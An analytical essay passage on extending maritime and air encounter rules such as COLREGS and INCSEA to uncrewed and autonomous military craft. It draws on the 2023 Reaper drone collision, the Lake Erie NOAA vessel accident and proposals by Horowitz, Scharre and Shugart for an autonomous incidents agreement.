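The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that a crew flies from the ground. On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Air Force Reaper on an unarmed reconnaissance flight in international airspace, about 75 miles southwest of Crimea. The fighters flew in front of it and dumped fuel on it several times. At about 7:03 Central European Time, one of them struck its propeller, and the crew had to bring the drone down in the sea, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023).

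Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. According to China Daily (2023), the ministry said the drone, flying with its transponders off, had entered an area that Russia had restricted and then lost control through its own "sharp maneuvering".

Two days later U.S. European Command published edited footage from the drone's camera, with a timeline. A fighter comes up from behind and releases fuel as it passes over. The propeller is still intact. On the second pass the fighter comes closer, again releasing fuel, and the picture cuts out for about a minute. When the picture returns, the propeller is damaged. The footage does not show the impact, but it is very hard to reconcile with the Russian denial.

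The encounter rules hardly applied to this case. The Code covers naval aircraft, and the drone belonged to the air force. INCSEA, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas, calls for commanders to approach the other side's aircraft with great caution, but it defines aircraft as manned.

General law offers more. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* relies on the duty of every state to use the high seas and the airspace above them with "due regard" for others. On this analysis, Russia was free to intercept the drone, but its pilots broke that duty by flying so close that one hit it. It is less certain that they also used force unlawfully, because lawyers disagree on whether that requires intent. Russia's best defence is the restricted area. A state at war may control the airspace immediately around its naval operations,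 and American military doctrine accepts this. If Russian ships were operating nearby and the drone put them at risk, the intercept was arguably lawful by that doctrine. Just Security considers this unlikely on the public facts. By contrast, Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told *USA Today* that Russia had acted within the laws of armed conflict, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

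Better-worded rules would probably not have saved the drone. Rules such as COLREGS and the Code work because both crews want to avoid a collision and need to know what the other will do. The Su-27 pilots flew dangerously to make the drone leave. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that the intercept and the aggressive behaviour were intentional, but that it was unclear whether the collision was, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). *Russian defence minister decorates pilots for downing U.S. drone* (Reuters, 2023) reported that, three days after the collision, the Russian defence ministry announced that its minister, Sergei Shoigu, had given the pilots awards. TASS later reported that these were Orders of Courage, for having "prevented" the drone from violating the restricted airspace. Pilots who expect a medal for such an intercept have little reason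 to follow a voluntary rule against it.

A minimum-distance rule could still have had some effect. The Russian pilots were aboard their aircraft, and General James Hecker, the American air commander in Europe, said both planes nearly crashed. The pilots presumably did not want to hit the propeller, so the rule might have mattered to them at the last moment. It would also have given Washington a specific breach to cite, though neither effect would have stopped the fuel dumping.

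### A constructed encounter: ten minutes and no answer

The rules were written with accidents in mind, and an invented example shows how they would work with an uncrewed vessel. A destroyer at 20 knots and another navy's uncrewed surface vessel at 15 knots are 6 nautical miles apart and approaching head-on. They close at 35 knots and would meet in a little over ten minutes. The times below assume that the bridge crew reacts quickly.

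| Step | Distance and time left | An operator answers | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 nautical miles, 10 minutes | Radar or lookouts find the vessel | Unchanged |
| Identify | 5.4 nautical miles, 9 minutes | The operator gives its name and nationality | Partly fails: markings may reveal the owner, but not whether anyone is in control |
| Call | 4.8 nautical miles, 8 minutes | The two sides agree on a channel | Fails |
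| Agree a manoeuvre | 4 nautical miles, 7 minutes | Both announce a turn to starboard | Fails |
| Keep clear | From 4 nautical miles | Both turn | The destroyer can turn, but its captain has to guess what the other vessel will do |

COLREGS already require both vessels to turn to starboard, so the destroyer's captain does not need an agreement to act. Suppose the destroyer turns 30 degrees to starboard at 4 nautical miles, ignoring the time the turn takes. If the uncrewed vessel makes the same turn, they pass about 2 nautical miles apart. If it holds its course, they pass about 1.2 nautical miles apart. If its software mistakenly turns it 30 degrees to port, they pass only about a third of a nautical mile, or 600 metres, apart. The captain would then have to turn again, with less time.

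An uncrewed vessel's silence is therefore unlikely to cause a collision in open water. The bigger problem is that the captain cannot tell whether the vessel has a broken radio, has lost its link to its operator or is on an attack run. A captain who suspects an attack has good reason to point weapons and fire-control radars at the vessel, which the Code asks commanders to avoid.

### Civil practice

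The example assumes that the destroyer's crew detects the vessel at 6 nautical miles. In a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, detection failed first. A 45-foot motor yacht ran into a 15.7-foot uncrewed research vessel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The smaller vessel jammed in one of the yacht's propeller units, and one person suffered a minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises them.

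Only about a foot of the research vessel's hull stood above the water, and the investigators thought the radar and tracking receivers on local pleasure boats were unlikely to pick it up. The vessel could not sound a warning. It was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, and its software could not assess traffic or avoid it. A remote pilot was on duty ashore but monitored the vessel only passively. The investigators concluded that it effectively had no proper lookout. They made six recommendations, including national standards for how easily other crews can detect such vessels and how well the vessels avoid collisions.

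A destroyer has far better sensors than a yacht, and a vessel doing 15 knots differs from one holding station. But small uncrewed craft often have low hulls, and if the destroyer's crew did not find the vessel until it was 2 nautical miles away, they would have only about three and a half minutes for all five steps. The Lake Erie vessel had a remote operator, which weakens the assumption that having one solves the problem. Fletcher and colleagues expect courts to hold a remote lookout to the same standard as one on a bridge.

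Operators may also switch off software that can avoid collisions. Three days before the Lake Erie collision, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing scull in Baltimore during a test for which its operators had disabled the anti-collision system. The rower jumped into the river just in time, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

The IMO's voluntary standard for merchant ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, so the Lake Erie vessel would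 have been far too small to be covered. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

The code does not cover warships. During the drafting, the committee agreed in principle to exclude government ships, according to IACS (2026), the association of the societies that inspect and certify ships. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which worked from an advanced draft, also found that the code would not apply to warships. A navy could adopt the standard anyway, but its vessel might still be unable to answer a voice call. The uncrewed vessel in the example would still have to follow COLREGS if it counts as a vessel. The navy that owns it would decide how good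 its lookout must be and whether anyone has to answer channel 16.

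## Proposals to cover uncrewed craft, and the parallel with military AI

Most proposals to bring uncrewed craft under the encounter rules start from INCSEA, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It regulated how the two navies' ships and aircraft behaved near each other but did not limit either navy's size or weapons. Analysts who want similar rules for uncrewed craft cite it as evidence that rivals can agree on such rules and mostly follow them.

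### INCSEA and its record

The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted two years later. According to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical matters and avoided political attention.

According to FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), INCSEA bars each side from simulating attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, performing aerobatics over its ships or dropping hazardous objects near them. Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information on incidents through their naval attachés, and their officers meet once a year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol added non-military ships to the agreement. Like the Code, INCSEA sets no minimum distance. The U.S.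 Naval Institute still described this issue as unresolved after Russian attack aircraft flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in April 2016.

Within two years of the signing, incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty, according to Pedrozo (2012). The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. But relations between the two countries were unusually good in the early 1970s, so some of the drop might have happened anyway, and Pedrozo attributes only part of the drop to INCSEA.

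The agreement faced a harder test in the early 1980s. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States alleged six violations in eight days and two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May, but the delegation went after a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, also quotes John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, who said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their planes approached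 Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman's account is better evidence than the counts because it explains how the agreement changed behaviour while relations were poor.

INCSEA did not stop deliberate collisions. On 12 February 1988, the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* sailed about 10 and 7 miles off Crimea, respectively, claiming the right of innocent passage. The Soviets warned them by radio, "I am authorized to strike your ship with one of ours," and two Soviet vessels then struck the American ships, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In messages that Aceves quotes, the *Yorktown* reported minor hull damage and two unusable missiles, and the *Caron* reported an INCSEA violation.

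INCSEA probably did not apply there. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* describes INCSEA, and the similar agreements that eleven other NATO members signed, as covering incidents outside territorial waters. The two American ships were inside the 12-mile territorial limit. In any case, the Soviet crews had orders to hit them and said so beforehand.

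### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They meant it to address two risks.

One risk is accidental escalation. A naval officer can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre thought that even the most advanced AI of 2021 could not, and that an autonomous craft would follow its programming even when the result made no sense. AI systems have since become much better at interpreting broad instructions. But a small vessel may run much simpler software, and a foreign captain cannot know how that software will interpret its orders.

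The other risk is doubt about intention. If an uncrewed vessel swerves towards a destroyer, its owner may have ordered the move, or the software may have misread a sensor. The destroyer's captain has to decide how to respond without knowing which. The owner can say afterwards that it was a malfunction, but the captain's government may not believe it.

The agreement would set rules of the road for autonomous craft, mainly at sea and in the air. States would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult on incidents, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the rules should be in writing. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that militaries have their own reasons to follow. One example is the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that breaks it will face enemies who never surrender.

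A state could also start alone by declaring that its autonomous craft will return fire but never fire first. If every state did the same, nobody would have a reason to shoot. This depends on the software recognising attacks correctly, because a false alarm would make a craft fire first while its owner believed it was returning fire.

Their warning comes from the First World War. The old law on capturing merchant ships required an attacker to get a ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but a submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, and the rule collapsed. Any rule that puts an autonomous craft at a serious disadvantage would probably collapse too.

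In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, also recommended US–China confidence-building measures that included military AI, citing INCSEA as an example. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for such measures because militaries can already use the technology but have not settled what future systems will look like. Horowitz (2026) still supports the idea but has modest expectations, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that INCSEA reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly" and that an AI version would work best in peacetime.

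### Shugart's three steps

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, turned the idea into specific amendments. His report deals with the United States and China and covers remotely piloted as well as autonomous craft.

In the War on the Rocks article *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart lists gaps in the existing texts. The 2014 US–China memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It discourages commanders from shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but gives no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. China's seizure of the glider in 2016 would have violated this provision if it had clearly covered underwater drones. Shugart also takes the Code to exclude uncrewed vessels,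 a stricter reading than its wording requires.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that the memorandum defines a military vessel by referring to the Law of the Sea Convention and to a paragraph of the Code. If the WPNS amended that paragraph, the two defence ministries would still have to agree that the new wording applied to their memorandum.

Shugart's first step needs no Chinese consent. The United States would declare that it applies the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, and other navies that use the Code would make matching statements. He suggests Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Next, Washington would negotiate small amendments through its existing maritime talks with Beijing, so that the agreements explicitly cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Last would come a fuller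 agreement. Across the report and the article, the main measures are:

- working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones
- standard signals, including one for a craft that has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control
- no blinding of navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, and no interference with control links
- a duty to fly uncrewed aircraft in a way that minimises the hazard to others
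- areas where uncrewed craft go unarmed, which either military could announce in a crisis
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels

Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from everything except the nuclear ban.

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution tried out these ideas in a tabletop exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The organisers gave each group of participants a different set of measures that the two countries had supposedly adopted before the crisis, and asked how events would unfold. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the work, lists American officials and officers, diplomatic experts, scholars and staff of AI companies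 among the participants.

They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart also reports a less encouraging finding, that the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis because each government might want to use uncrewed craft for moves it would not risk with a crew. He calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because destroying a drone sends a message without killing anyone. Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese officials among the participants, so the exercise is better evidence of how Americans would treat the rules than of what Beijing would do.

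Shugart told Breaking Defense that a unilateral declaration would require little of the United States, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. For the same reason, the declaration would not make American craft much safer. Its main use would be to let other captains know what to expect, which matters most when a vessel does not answer the radio. Shugart also hopes it would put pressure on Beijing, though he concedes that it might make Beijing more suspicious.

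### What another crew can check

Shugart thinks rules between states that distrust each other should cover things each can verify. A ship's crew can see where an uncrewed vessel is, how fast it is moving and what lights and markings it has. They can compare the position it broadcasts with their own radar, and can sometimes see whether it carries weapons. They cannot readily tell whether a person or software is steering it, or how it will respond to an attack. They may not know whose it is, because states sell the same models to several buyers and contractors operate some craft for navies, as the company Saildrone did for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf region.

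His own proposals do not all pass this test.

| Measure | What another crew can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Working radio frequency | Whether anyone answers | Whether a person or software is answering |
| "Gone rogue" signal | Whether the craft sends it | Whether the operator has really lost control |
| No blinding or jamming | The effect on their own craft, and sometimes the source | Whether the other side meant to do it |
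| Unarmed areas | Weapons carried in the open | Weapons inside the hull |
| No nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Whether there is one aboard |

The "gone rogue" signal would be useful because it addresses the captain's main uncertainty. But it would also give a government an excuse, since an operator could send the signal and then steer the craft at a foreign ship. Horowitz and Scharre have the same worry about markings that show how autonomous a craft is. Such markings help only if states have good reasons to be truthful, and a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be worse than having no signal.

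Shugart recommends the ban even though he lists nuclear weapons among the things that outsiders cannot readily verify. The ban may still make sense because, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, a state that wants people in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons can accept limits without first verifying that others do the same. That argument does not work for a rule against jamming, because the side that keeps the rule loses something if the other cheats.

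### How far the parallel with AI goes

Conduct rules suit AI that steers a vessel or aircraft because anyone nearby can watch what the craft does, even though they cannot inspect a rival's software. A captain who sees an approaching vessel turn to starboard does not need to know whether an officer or a program made the decision.

A foreign navy's years of good conduct are some evidence of how its crews will behave next month, because training and habits change slowly. But a software update can change how a whole fleet of uncrewed vessels behaves overnight, without any visible change to the vessels.

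Much military AI does not control a vehicle. If a program tells a commander that an approaching patrol plane is probably about to attack, and the commander puts the ship on alert, the other side sees the alert but not the advice. It cannot tell whether faulty software or a nervous commander caused the alert. With targeting software, outsiders see only the strike. In nuclear command, a serious fault might first become visible as a launch. INCSEA's annual reviews worked because officers could discuss what a particular ship did on a particular day, and they would rarely have such a specific case to discuss with these uses of AI.

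The measures proposed for hidden AI mostly involve disclosure. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that militaries publish how they test AI systems or agree on common testing standards. They acknowledge that sharing good testing methods would help rivals field better weapons.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of what a model can do, labels showing where content came from, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and shared test data. Lawfare also discusses data exchange and model evaluations as measures for military AI. Companies build most foundation models, so navies and defence ministries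 could not carry out the workshop's proposals alone. The proposals also require more trust than a rule about lights, because each side has to believe what the other chooses to disclose.

Governments have so far agreed on general principles. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees the second agreement as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. That agreement covers the use of AI that is hardest to check from outside, which fits the earlier point that each government can want nuclear limits whatever the other does.

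Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The United States launched it in 2023 and sought support from willing states instead of waiting for the slow UN talks on a binding treaty. Neither the declaration nor the Biden–Xi agreement contains rules for encounters at sea. The US–China maritime talks under the MMCA would be the obvious place to negotiate such rules, and Horowitz suggests building on them. His autonomous incidents agreement was still a proposal in 2026.

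### Objections to extending the rules

Shugart accepts that states break such rules when it suits them. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, yet their soldiers killed each other there in 2020. But the soldiers fought with fists and clubs, and Shugart thinks the agreements on weapons near the border may have kept the death toll down. A broken rule can also do harm, because the injured side may escalate in response or stop following other rules. On balance, the record supports having rules to prevent accidents, as long as nobody relies on them to stop a government that wants a confrontation.

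Some American critics oppose even the existing model. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo argues against an INCSEA with China because much Chinese harassment comes from law enforcement ships, cargo ships and fishing boats, which the agreement would not cover. He also thinks it would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as the equal of the American and former Soviet fleets, and that existing rules are enough. His point about fishing boats applies equally to any agreement that adds uncrewed craft but still covers only navies. His claim that existing rules are enough is much weaker for uncrewed craft, which those rules barely mention.

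Beijing has a different reason to hesitate, because rules that make encounters safer also make foreign patrols near China safer. Shugart writes in War on the Rocks that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations. If so, a safety rule would reduce their leverage. Supporters can reply that China has already accepted the Code and the 2014 memorandum without accepting the patrols, and that INCSEA also gave the Soviets a way to change American behaviour. An agreement with advance notice of drone deployments, or areas closed to drones, would give Beijing something in return. However, Horowitz and Scharre note that the riskiest areas are those where states dispute ownership, and accepting a closed area there could look like giving up a claim.

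China also tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. According to Shugart's report, some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to see inside the Soviet Union, and Beijing generally prefers multilateral verification to bilateral. Rules on lights, signals and manoeuvres avoid most of this problem because a Chinese destroyer's crew could check compliance with their own radar and binoculars, without foreign inspectors boarding any vessel. China's preference for multilateral arrangements is also a reason to work through the WPNS.

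The hardest objection to answer is that states may be better off leaving uncrewed craft exempt. A government can lose a drone without explaining a death, so a rival can respond forcefully to a patrol and both sides can still back down. The cases so far fit this view, since neither the seized glider nor the drone lost over the Black Sea led to fighting. A rule that gave a drone the same protection as a crewed plane might remove this option, or make the loss of a machine seem worth a military response.

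But the argument supports only a partial exemption, because it concerns interference with uncrewed craft and not whether those craft should show lights, answer calls or keep out of the way. An uncrewed vessel that hits a crewed ship can kill people, and a captain who mistakes one for an attacker may fire on other targets too. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uncrewed maritime vehicles to become smaller, cheaper and stealthier, and warns that using them for pressure short of war could contribute to unpredictable escalation. Navies could apply the traffic and signalling rules to uncrewed craft now and negotiate separately over how far to protect them from interference. Shugart's exemption clause does not separate the two issues, and would let either side suspend the signalling rules in a crisis along with the rest.
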